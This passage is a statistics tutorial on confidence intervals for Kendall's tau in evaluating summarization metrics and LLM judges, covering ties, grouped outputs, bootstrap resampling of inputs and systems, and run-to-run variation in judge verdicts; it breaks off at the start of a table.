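The standard error of z, the Fisher transform of tau, is about √(0.437/(n − 4)), where n is the number of outputs. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) takes the constant 0.437 from a 1957 paper by Fieller, Hartley and Pearson. For a tau of 0.40 on 100 outputs, z is 0.424 and the standard error is √(0.437/96) = 0.067. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.424 ± 0.132, which converts back to a tau between 0.28 and 0.50.

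Rearranging the formula gives the number of outputs needed for a half-width w on the stretched scale:

n = 4 + 0.437 × (1.96 / w)²

An interval around tau with a half-width of 0.1 requires about 172 independent outputs, and a half-width of 0.05 requires about 676, so halving the interval's width takes nearly four times as much data.

| Independent outputs | Half-width on the stretched scale | Interval around a tau of 0.40 | Pairs in the right order |
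|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 to 0.55 | 61% to 77% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 64% to 75% |
| 172 | 0.10 | 0.31 to 0.48 | 66% to 74% |
| 676 | 0.05 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 68% to 72% |

Many published improvements in tau are 0.02 to 0.05, so a test set of 100 outputs leaves more uncertainty about each metric's tau than the size of the gain. (Comparing two metrics on the same outputs is a more precise exercise, because much of the error affects both.)

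Bonett and Wright also give sample sizes for a chosen width on the ordinary scale, where intervals narrow as tau rises. For an interval 0.2 wide from end to end, a study needs 143 outputs if tau is about 0.3, 99 if it is about 0.5 and 49 if it is about 0.7. Under a normal distribution, Pearson's correlation needs about as many outputs as tau for an equivalent interval. A tau of 0.3 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.45, and an interval 0.2 wide in tau is about 0.28 wide in Pearson's terms, which would take about 127 outputs. Pearson's correlation needs 320 outputs for an interval 0.2 wide at a value of 0.3, but this is a weaker relationship and a narrower interval than the same values represent for tau.

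The formula assumes that the metric and human scores jointly follow a normal distribution, possibly after rescaling each set of scores in a way that preserves its order. Bonett and Wright limit it to tau values between −0.8 and 0.8, and cite a simulation in which it worked reasonably well with more than ten observations. It applies to tau-a on scores without ties and requires every output to be an independent draw.

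### Heavy ties

Human ratings are full of ties, and Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, work out what ties do to the uncertainty. The simplest case is a metric that has no relation to the human scores. Let t₂ be the probability that two randomly chosen outputs have the same score, and t₃ the probability that three do. Then:

variance of tau-b ≈ (4 / 9n) × (1 − t₃)/(1 − t₂) for the human scores × (1 − t₃)/(1 − t₂) for the metric

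Without ties, both fractions equal 1 and the variance is 0.444/n, close to the formula's 0.437. If the human labels are thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the human fraction is 1.5 however lopsided the labels are, and the interval for tau-b should be about 23% wider than the Fisher-type formula gives. With five equally common ratings, the fraction is 1.2 and the interval should be about 11% wider. If the labels and the metric both have two values, the variance is (4/9 × 1.5 × 1.5)/n = 1/n, and the interval should be about 50% wider.

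When the metric does agree with people, the uncertainty has to come from the data. Pohle and colleagues' method starts by scoring each output on how well it fits the overall agreement. For tau-a, this is the number of concordant pairs that the output belongs to, minus the discordant ones, divided by the number of other outputs. In the earlier example of six outputs, A belongs to five concordant pairs out of five and gets 1.0, while B has three concordant pairs, one discordant pair and a tie, and gets 0.4. The others get 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The average of the six is tau-a, 0.667, and:

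standard error of tau-a ≈ √(4 × variance of these values / n) = √(4 × 0.0356 / 6) = 0.154

Six outputs are far too few for a useful interval, but the calculation is the same for 600. Tau-b and gamma need extra terms because the number of ties also varies from sample to sample. The researchers have published an R package that calculates all of these intervals. In their simulations, the intervals covered the true value about as often as intended, except when the association was very strong, and Fisher's transformation largely fixed that problem.

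One of their examples shows how far off the simple formula can be. The data are counts of two plant species on 100 plots of rainforest in Trinidad, and many plots have the same small counts. The table compares their 90% intervals with those from the Fisher-type formula.

| Coefficient | Estimate | Fisher-type formula | Allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.124 | 0.01 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
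| tau-b | 0.199 | 0.09 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| gamma | 0.302 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.50 |

The simple interval is slightly too wide for tau-a, about a quarter too narrow for tau-b, and less than half the right width for gamma. Thumbs-up labels and an LLM judge's whole-number scores are tied at least as often as plant counts, so the simple interval is a poor choice for them.

### Outputs that share an input

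A test set of 100 articles and 16 systems has 1,600 outputs, and putting n = 1,600 into the formula gives a half-width of only 0.03. This is almost certainly too small, because the outputs come from only 100 articles and those for the same article are not independent. All 16 summaries of a difficult article tend to be poor, and an article that makes the metric inaccurate for one summary may do so for all 16.

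Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much grouped questions change the standard error of language models' average scores. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34, about three times as much, after allowing for the shared passages. On MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction depends on how similar the scores within a group are, which can't be worked out from the number of questions.

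*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, has 200 sets of background literature with four proposals for each, which make six pairs per set and 1,200 pairs in total. When the researchers redrew whole sets instead of single pairs, the confidence intervals for the models' strength were moderately wider, by 11% to 27%. The ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 redraws.

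The same problem affects bootstrap intervals that resample outputs one at a time. Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021), in *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, resampled SummEval's 1,700 summaries this way and got a 95% interval of 0.246 to 0.310 for the tau between BERTScore and the experts' relevance ratings. The Fisher-type formula with n = 1,700 gives almost the same range, 0.249 to 0.307. Both methods treat the summaries as 1,700 unrelated observations, so their agreement doesn't show that either interval is right.

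Resampling individual outputs remains common, and it is fine if each output has its own input. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a paper on a German tax-law model, checked an LLM grader against people with tau-b and resampled individual graded statements 10,000 times. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) resampled individual responses 5,000 times for intervals on the correlation between LLM judges and human ratings. If several statements or responses belong to the same question, these intervals will be too narrow.

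### The bootstrap step by step

The bootstrap uses the test set as a stand-in for the wider world of inputs and systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out a version for tables of scores:

1. Arrange the metric scores in a table with a row for each of N inputs and a column for each of J systems. Arrange the human scores in a second table of the same shape.
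2. Draw N inputs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Draw J systems at random in the same way.
4. Build two new tables from the scores where the drawn rows and columns cross, using the same draws for the metric and the human scores.
5. Calculate tau on the new tables, with the same version and grouping as the original.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times and sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

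More repetitions make the ends of the interval vary less between calculations, but they can't narrow it, since only new data reduce the sampling error.

Skipping step 3 means redrawing only the inputs, which shows how tau might change if the same systems wrote about new articles. This suits a company that will use the metric on its own one or two systems. Skipping step 2 means redrawing only the systems, which shows how tau might change with new systems on the same articles. Someone who publishes a metric for others to use on their own systems and texts needs to redraw both inputs and systems.

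In the previous section's invented table of three articles and three systems, the system-level tau of 1 depends entirely on Article 1. If the systems are fixed and three articles are redrawn with replacement, there are 27 equally likely draws. Tau is 1 in every draw that includes Article 1. In the other 8 draws, or 30%, the metric's averages rank the systems in reverse and tau is −1, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 1.

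### Why the rows and columns have to stay together

Drawing a row includes all the outputs for that input, and drawing a column includes all the outputs from that system. The new data therefore keeps the difficulty shared by outputs for the same article, or the quality shared by outputs from the same system. A within-input tau requires this approach because it is computed from several summaries of the same article.

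Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, calculated what goes wrong otherwise, using the average of all the scores in a table as the test case. (A method that fails for an average can't be trusted for anything more complicated, such as a correlation.) In Owen's model, each score is the sum of an overall level, an effect of its row, an effect of its column and some noise. Suppose that 16 systems each summarize 100 articles, and that the article effects, the system effects and the noise all have a variance of 1. The true standard error of the average is then √(1/100 + 1/16 + 1/1,600) = 0.270. The bootstrap estimates, on average, work out as follows:

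| What the bootstrap redraws | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|
| Single outputs | 0.043 |
| Articles | 0.103 |
| Systems | 0.243 |
| Articles and systems | 0.265 |

Resampling single outputs gives an interval less than a sixth of the correct width. Resampling articles gives the correct interval for these 16 systems, but doesn't account for how the result would vary with a different set of 16.

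Owen cites McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap can get the variance of an average exactly right for data with crossed rows and columns. In large tables, redrawing both rows and columns overstates the variance slightly because it counts the noise about three times. In this example, the small number of systems has the opposite effect, and the estimate is 2% too low.

### Testing the intervals on held-out data

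Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested the methods on three collections of human-rated summaries: SummEval, REALSumm and TAC 2008, which has 58 systems and 48 inputs. In each trial, they randomly split both the systems and the inputs in half. They used one half of each to calculate a 95% interval for the correlation between human scores and QAEval, a metric that checks summaries by question answering. They then calculated the correlation on the other halves. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 trials per method in which this second correlation fell inside the interval.

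| Method | System-level: TAC | SummEval | REALSumm | Within-input: TAC | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-type formula | 72 | 87 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Redraw inputs | 58 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 73 | 62 |
| Redraw systems | 76 | 81 | 80 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| Redraw both | 82 | 98 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 88 |

For the system-level correlation, intervals from redrawing only inputs held 58% to 70% of the time, and those from redrawing both inputs and systems held 82% to 98% of the time. The researchers recommend redrawing both. At system level, redrawing only systems came closer to the target than redrawing only inputs, so they conclude that the choice of systems contributes more of the uncertainty.

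The 95% target used to judge the methods is too strict for this test. It applies to how often an interval contains the true correlation, but the simulation checked how often it contained a second estimate, which has its own sampling error. *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) explains the distinction for averages. The gap between two independent estimates has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single estimate, so an interval of ±1.96 standard errors around one of them covers gaps of only up to 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard deviations. A correct 95% interval therefore contains the next estimate about 83% of the time.

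Against the 83% benchmark, redrawing only inputs still gives intervals that are much too narrow, so the main finding holds. Redrawing only systems looks nearly adequate for the system-level correlation, at 76% to 81%, but not for the within-input one. Redrawing both gives intervals that are about right on TAC and somewhat too wide elsewhere, which is the safer error. The 83% is approximate here because it assumes normally distributed estimates, and a correlation across eight SummEval systems is not close to normally distributed.

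The formula's 100% coverage on within-input correlations means its intervals were too wide to be useful. A within-input correlation is an average over dozens of articles, and the formula cannot account for how much this averaging steadies the result. The simulation used only one metric and Pearson's correlation, so it tests the choice of what to redraw but gives no direct coverage figures for tau.

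### ROUGE's interval in wrongly ordered pairs

Deutsch and colleagues then resampled both inputs and systems to calculate confidence intervals for Kendall's tau, using the full collections and a range of metrics. On SummEval, the system-level interval for ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, was −0.09 to 0.84.

Without ties, a metric orders a share (1 − tau)/2 of the pairs wrongly. At the upper end of the interval, 0.84, ROUGE-2 would misorder about 8% of SummEval's 120 pairs of systems, or about 10 pairs. At the lower end, −0.09, it would misorder about 55%, or about 65 pairs. (The paper gives 9% and 54%.) ROUGE-2 could therefore be an excellent guide to which summarizer people prefer, or slightly worse than chance.

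The ends of the interval are its least likely values, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the true tau is not close to either. On TAC 2008, with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74, which corresponds to 26% to 13% of system pairs in the wrong order. They also cite an estimate by Rankel and colleagues that ROUGE wrongly ordered about 37% of pairs among the best systems in the 2008 to 2011 TAC competitions. The top systems are harder to rank, so this is consistent with the lower error rate across all 58.

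Intervals were mostly higher and narrower on REALSumm than on SummEval, even though both contain summaries of the same kind of news articles. REALSumm's creators chose summaries to cover a wide range of metric scores, while SummEval's creators chose them at random. A deliberate mix of good and bad summaries is easier to rank, so Deutsch and colleagues consider SummEval closer to how metrics are used in practice. A narrow interval can therefore come from an easy test set, and the bootstrap cannot correct this because it resamples the same set.

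Calculating the metric's averages on every available input, as in the previous section, would narrow the system-level intervals.

### Reference summaries are a sample too

For metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore, the human-written reference texts are another source of sampling error, because other writers would have written different ones. The usual bootstrap holds them fixed. SummEval has 11 reference summaries for each article, so Braun and colleagues could resample the references as well. They recalculated the scores and correlations 500,000 times, using tau-c and the experts' ratings.

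| Quality | Interval with fixed references | Added width from redrawing references | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.246 to 0.310 | 0.026 | 40% |
| Coherence | 0.245 to 0.307 | 0.011 | 17% |
| Consistency | 0.041 to 0.117 | 0.002 | 3% |

The interval widened most for relevance and coherence, the qualities on which BERTScore agreed best with the experts. The experiment was computationally feasible because BERTScore's score against several references is the highest of its scores against each one. The program could therefore compare every summary with every reference once, then look up the maximum for each redraw.

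The 40% is relative to an interval that was probably too narrow, because the redraws treated summaries of the same article as unrelated. Redrawing whole articles would probably widen that interval, and the references would then account for a smaller share of the total width. Eleven draws with replacement contain only about seven different references on average, so each redraw tests BERTScore with fewer references than it really had, which may change the level of its scores as well as their spread. Most test sets have a single reference per input, so the references can't be redrawn and the interval applies only to those particular texts.

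The human scores also come from a sample of raters, so when a study uses agreement between raters as a standard, that agreement should have its own interval. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) tested a language model as a judge that listens to recorded conversations with voice assistants and rates them on eight qualities. The researchers resampled whole conversations, keeping all eight ratings together. For audio clarity, the interval was 0.34 to 0.58 for the three human raters' average Spearman correlation with one another and 0.00 to 0.30 for the judge's correlation with people. The two intervals overlapped on the other seven qualities, which the researchers took as a sign that the judge was about as good as another rater. For the handling of accents, though, the human raters' own correlation was only 0.08 and its interval, −0.01 to 0.29,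 included zero, so overlap there is weak evidence of a good judge.

### Few systems

For a system-level tau, the n in the Fisher-type formula is the number of systems. With 16 systems and a tau of 0.45, the interval is 0.11 to 0.70. With five systems and a tau of 0.60, it would be −0.54 to 0.96, but five is below the recommended range for the formula.

The bootstrap also becomes unreliable, and its intervals can be too narrow or too wide. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) reports that intervals using the 2.5% and 97.5% cut-offs cover the true value far too rarely in small samples. For an average, such an interval is only about 63% as wide as the standard textbook interval with five values, and about 89% as wide with 16. Correlations can behave differently. In the simulation by Deutsch and colleagues, the SummEval intervals came from only eight systems and still contained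 the held-out correlation 98% of the time. Eight draws with replacement contain about five different systems on average, and a correlation across five systems varies more than one across eight, which would make the interval too wide.

A redraw that contains the same system twice also has an artificial tie, because the two copies have identical metric scores and identical human scores. On average, 1/J of the pairs are such copies, which is 6% with 16 systems and 20% with five. Tau-a counts these pairs in its denominator, so its redrawn values are too close to zero by the same percentage. Tau-b avoids this by leaving out pairs that are tied on both scores. If every draw picks the same system, tau-b is undefined, and the program has to discard that redraw.

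With five or six systems, a list of each system's average metric and human scores is more informative than an interval for the system-level tau. The researcher can still resample the inputs and report how often each pair of systems keeps its order, as long as the report states that the result applies only to those systems.

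## Repeating the run, and what an interval over runs covers

The intervals in the previous section show how much tau could change with other inputs, systems or reference texts, but they treat the metric's scores for the existing outputs as fixed. With many current metrics, those scores also change from run to run. If a researcher runs an LLM judge twice on the same summaries, some of the ratings will differ, and so will tau. Researchers often run the whole procedure several times and report the average tau with a "±" figure. That figure measures only the variation between runs, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty from limited test data.

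### What changes between runs

| Source | What differs from run to run | Who will meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sampling | The model picks each word at random from its probabilities | Everyone who uses the metric |
| Serving | The provider's computers process identical requests slightly differently | Everyone who uses the metric through a provider |
| Training seed | The random starting weights and the order of the training examples | Anyone who retrains the metric |
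| Prompt optimisation | The automatic search settles on different instructions or examples | Anyone who repeats the search |
| Data split | Which rated outputs go into training, tuning and testing | Anyone who retrains or repeats the search on a new split |

Someone who downloads a finished metric gets one set of weights or one prompt, so only the first two rows apply. If a paper's five runs include five prompt searches, their spread shows what a developer can expect from running the search on new data, but it may greatly overstate how much one finished prompt's scores vary. Five runs of a single finished prompt can't show how much its results depend on a lucky search. A paper therefore needs to state what changed between its runs.

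Judge sampling depends on a setting called temperature. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number y, and the probability of token i at temperature T is:

probability of i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

Suppose a judge is choosing between a rating of 4 with y = 2.0 and a rating of 5 with y = 1.8. At a temperature of T = 1, it answers 4 about 55% of the time. At T = 0.1, it does so about 88% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

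A judge's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, which should in theory make them repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change when a provider processes many users' requests together. If two tokens have almost the same y, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the judge picks, and the rest of its answer then follows from a different word. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists two other suspected causes. Some models send each request through only part of the network, and which part can depend on the other requests that arrive at the same time. Providers also run the same model on different hardware. Ayyagari measured the effects of this variation but did not isolate the causes.

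### How much judges vary, even at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. A model's accuracy on a task could differ by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. On college maths questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, but on a simple logic task it did so for 99.6%. Longer answers varied more, so judges that write an explanation before the score may also vary more. The smallest Llama model gave identical results when the researchers ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. This suggests that the way models are served causes much of the variation, although the researchers tested this with only one model.

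LLM judges have the same problem. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses an LLM judge to pass or fail answers. The program never set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and disagreement on one borderline answer reached about 50% over 20 runs. When Tamba made the judge always choose the most probable token, its verdicts on one or two of seven borderline answers still changed. The proportion would be much lower on ordinary answers, which are easier to judge.

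Some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting. Tamba reports this for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and it was also true of three of the five judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna).

Identical requests can also produce different rankings. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports resending 100 byte-identical judge requests after at least a day. The judge returned the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the 99 the researchers had required. In a separate comparison, the typical agreement between two batches was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, so waiting a day made almost no difference to agreement.

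Ayyagari's study is the most useful for leaderboards. Four LLM judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline's, making each comparison ten times at temperature 0. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates may be higher, because the provider may have answered some repeated requests with stored responses.

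Verdicts vary more when sampling is turned on. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. For the median question the figure was only 4% to 6%, so a minority of questions accounted for most of the disagreement. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the variation comes from a preference for one position rather than from chance. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, so verdicts can depend heavily on which prompt an automatic search chooses.

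Individual verdicts vary much more between runs than totals do, because verdicts that change in opposite directions largely cancel out over hundreds of items. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge labels summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source. Qwen3, the most repeatable of the three, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 between runs, just under the usual 0.8 threshold, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points. In Ayyagari's data, the average tau between two runs of the same judge, each ranking the ten models, was 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the judge.

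### An interval from five runs

Suppose five runs of a metric on the same test set give taus of 0.30, 0.36, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.39. The mean is 1.66 / 5 = 0.332, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.00788. Then:

standard deviation = √(0.00788 / 4) = 0.044

standard error of the mean = 0.044 / √5 = 0.020

The standard deviation measures how far single runs spread, and the standard error measures how far the average of five runs is likely to be from the average of endless runs. The half-width of a 95% interval is the standard error times a multiplier that depends on how well the standard deviation is known. Five runs give only a rough estimate of it, so the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution. With four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs, the multiplier is 2.776, which gives a half-width of 0.055 and an interval from 0.277 to 0.387. If the standard deviation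 were known exactly, the multiplier would be the normal distribution's 1.96, and the half-width would be 0.039.

All of these figures can appear after a "±" sign:

| What "±" stands for | Value | Chance that the range contains the average over endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.020 | 63% |
| 95% interval with the normal value | 0.039 | 88% |
| Standard deviation | 0.044 | 91% |
| 95% interval with Student's t | 0.055 | 95% |

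The last column assumes that results are normally distributed across runs. Under that assumption, a "95%" interval calculated from five runs with the normal value contains the true mean only 88% of the time. NumPy, a common Python library, divides by 5 instead of 4 by default and gives a standard deviation of 0.040, almost the same as the normal half-width. A reader who sees "0.33 ± 0.04" therefore can't tell whether 0.04 is a standard deviation or the half-width of an interval.

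If a paper reports a standard deviation after "±", a reader can convert it to a 95% confidence interval for the mean. The half-width of the t interval is 1.24 times the standard deviation for five runs and 2.48 times for three. For example, Haldar and Hockenmaier report Llama 3.1's accuracy over three runs as 59.1 ± 2.06 and label 2.06 a standard deviation, so the 95% interval for the mean would be about 59.1 ± 5.1.

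Someone who plans to use the metric once needs a different range again, because a single run varies more than an average. The 95% range for one further run on the same test data is:

0.332 ± 2.776 × 0.044 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.332 ± 0.135

That is 0.20 to 0.47, wider than the spread of the five runs themselves.

The t interval assumes that the runs are independent and vary normally, and five values are too few to check this. Atil and colleagues ran two models 20 times on the college maths questions and found that the accuracies were not normally distributed, with the mean and median far from the most common value. They reported a p-value below 10⁻⁹, but testing 20 values against a normal curve fitted to them cannot give a p-value that small, so their plots are better evidence than the test. Printing all five taus takes one line and lets readers see any outlier.

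It also stops a developer from quoting only the best run. Among five draws from the same normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.38 here. A best run of 0.39 is therefore about what we would expect if all five were equally good. If the runs differ only through judge sampling, the next one will probably be closer to 0.33. If they differ in their prompts, the best prompt may really be better, but confirming that requires new test data.

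### What more runs cannot reduce

All five runs use the same outputs and the same human ratings. If that sample happens to favour the metric, it does so in every run, and averaging does not remove the effect. For R runs on one test set, the variance of the mean tau is roughly:

variance of mean tau ≈ test-data variance + run variance / R

The test-data variance is what would remain with all run-to-run variation averaged out. Suppose its square root, the test-data error, is 0.10, which is about what the previous section's formula gives for a tau of 0.33 on 40 independent outputs. With the run standard deviation of 0.044 from the example, the errors are:

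| Runs | Error from runs alone | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Endless | 0 | 0.100 |

The interval over five runs was 0.28 to 0.39. An approximate 95% interval that also includes uncertainty from the test data is 0.332 ± 1.96 × 0.102, or 0.13 to 0.53. Twenty runs would make the first interval less than half as wide but leave the second almost unchanged.

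Doubling the number of outputs would reduce the error far more than extra runs would. The test-data error would fall to 0.071 and the total error of a single run to about 0.083, which is lower than any number of runs on the original outputs could reach. Doubling the outputs takes as many judge calls as two runs on the original set, but the new outputs also need human ratings, which are usually the expensive part.

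BLEU gives the same scores every time, so five runs produce five identical taus and an interval of zero width, which leaves out BLEU's test-data error. A results table that lists BLEU at 0.25 ± 0.00 and an LLM judge at 0.33 ± 0.06 makes BLEU look like the better-measured metric, although both figures depend on the same 40 outputs. Ryan and colleagues' intervals over five runs, for instance, should be read as covering only the variation between runs.

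Ayyagari used the rankings of ten models on Arena-Hard to test how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Each ranking has nine pairs of neighbouring models. Ayyagari called a pair unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 bootstrap redraws, and ran the bootstrap in three ways.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Unresolved, redrawing prompts | Unresolved, redrawing runs | Unresolved, redrawing both |
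|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The first bootstrap column averages each judge's ten runs, which makes the judge behave almost like a deterministic metric. Most neighbouring models in the rankings were still unresolved, and adding run-to-run variation raised the number of unresolved pairs for only one judge. Haiku's verdicts hardly ever changed, yet its ranking was no better resolved than the others. These counts depend on how close the ten models are in quality, and the study did not compare any ranking with a human one. The result fits the formula, because adding a small variance to a large one changes the total very little.

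Repeated runs are still worth doing because nobody knows in advance whether the run variance is small. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) generated and graded answers from several question-answering systems three times, using the same 100 questions about Korean policy reports. Some differences between systems in the first run shrank or reversed in later runs. The researchers note that the extra runs improved the estimates for these questions but did not add independent questions.

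The bootstrap can estimate both parts of the variance together, but how to resample depends on why the runs differ. Judge sampling adds separate noise to each output's score, so redrawing the outputs from a single run already captures it, and adding the run variance afterwards would count it twice. A training seed or an optimised prompt affects all the scores in a run. Redrawing outputs from one run misses this variation, so each redraw should also pick one whole run at random.

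Random splits of the same data overlap, so the runs are not independent samples. If each run tests on a different random half of 100 rated outputs, any two test sets share about half of their outputs, and the mean tau over many splits only approaches the tau for those 100 outputs. Dividing the standard deviation by √R gives an interval whose width shrinks towards zero as the researcher adds splits, even with no new ratings. Five separate test sets, each with its own inputs, would give an interval that covers the choice of inputs.

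Repeating the run also does not reveal a bias that is the same in every run. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges using about 541,000 judgements. Two judges already in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but also a strong bias towards answers in a particular position.

### One judge repeated, five judges compared

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim measured the repeatability of LLM judges and their agreement with people. They took 4,000 comparisons between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, where each comparison had one visitor's vote. Five LLM judges saw every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. A system won only if the judge chose it both times, and any other result counted as a tie. Han and Kim turned each judge's verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model,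 which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses, and compared that ranking with the one from the human votes. Each judge repeated the whole procedure twice more on 500 of the comparisons.

| Judge | Same verdict all three times | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.889 | 2 |
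| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.167 | 15 |

Every judge mostly repeated its own verdicts, but the taus range from 0.17 to 0.89. An interval over one judge's runs would not have shown this. Opus and Luna differ by six percentage points in repeatability and by 0.50 in tau. The two most repeatable judges also have the highest taus, but five judges are too few to establish a pattern, and only Flash-Lite and Haiku ran at temperature 0.

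Han and Kim had registered a prediction of a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.667. The larger Claude models agreed with the voters less than Haiku did. The votes record what visitors liked, not whether the answers were correct, so lower agreement doesn't mean the larger models' verdicts were worse.

Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so tau changes in steps of 0.056, and the gap between 0.889 and 0.667 comes from four pairs. When Han and Kim redrew the comparisons 1,000 times and kept the nine systems fixed, the median judge's tau had an interval of 0.56 to 0.72. If the systems are also treated as a sample, the previous section's formula gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.88 for a tau of 0.667, though nine is slightly below the number of observations the formula is meant for.

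The researchers also simulated judges that had the same rates of ties and agreement with voters as the real ones, but made errors at random. The real judges' taus all lay within the simulated 95% ranges. With nine systems, tau therefore can't distinguish a judge with a consistent bias from one whose errors are random.

Other parts of the data show consistent biases, which rerunning the judges would reproduce. Averaged over the relevant comparisons, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is 0. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own makers. The votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. All five judges scored the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than people did.

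People had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. On 22 of these, samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite almost always pointed to the system people preferred. Luna did not do this reliably on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts each.

Requiring a second judge to agree could remove wrong conclusions but not add right ones. Luna alone reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, and 15 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so requiring them to agree changed nothing.

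Luna's poor result may come from its settings. Han and Kim turned its reasoning off, whereas Opus and Sonnet ran with low reasoning. They also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing part of the results, and describe the reason as logistical. Neither point affects the comparison between repeatability and tau for the other four judges, where the range is still 0.67 to 0.89.

### Averaging judge calls, and how to allocate them

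Papers sometimes mix up two uses of repeated runs. The average of five taus estimates how well one run of the judge agrees with people. Averaging the five scores for each output before calculating a single tau evaluates a different metric, one that calls the judge five times per output.

The second tau is usually higher, because noise in the scores weakens their correlation with the human ratings. Suppose a judge's scores from one call have a reliability of 0.80, and their Pearson correlation with the human ratings would be 0.60 without judge noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.95 for the average of five calls. The taus in the table come from multiplying 0.60 by the square root of the reliability, then converting the result to tau with the formula for normally distributed scores.

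| Calls per output | Reliability | Pearson correlation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Endless | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Five calls per output give most of the possible gain. Anyone who uses the judge with a single call per output should expect a tau of 0.36, even if the paper reports 0.40.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's SummaC results show a similar gain for yes-or-no labels. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give both labels equal weight.

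| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
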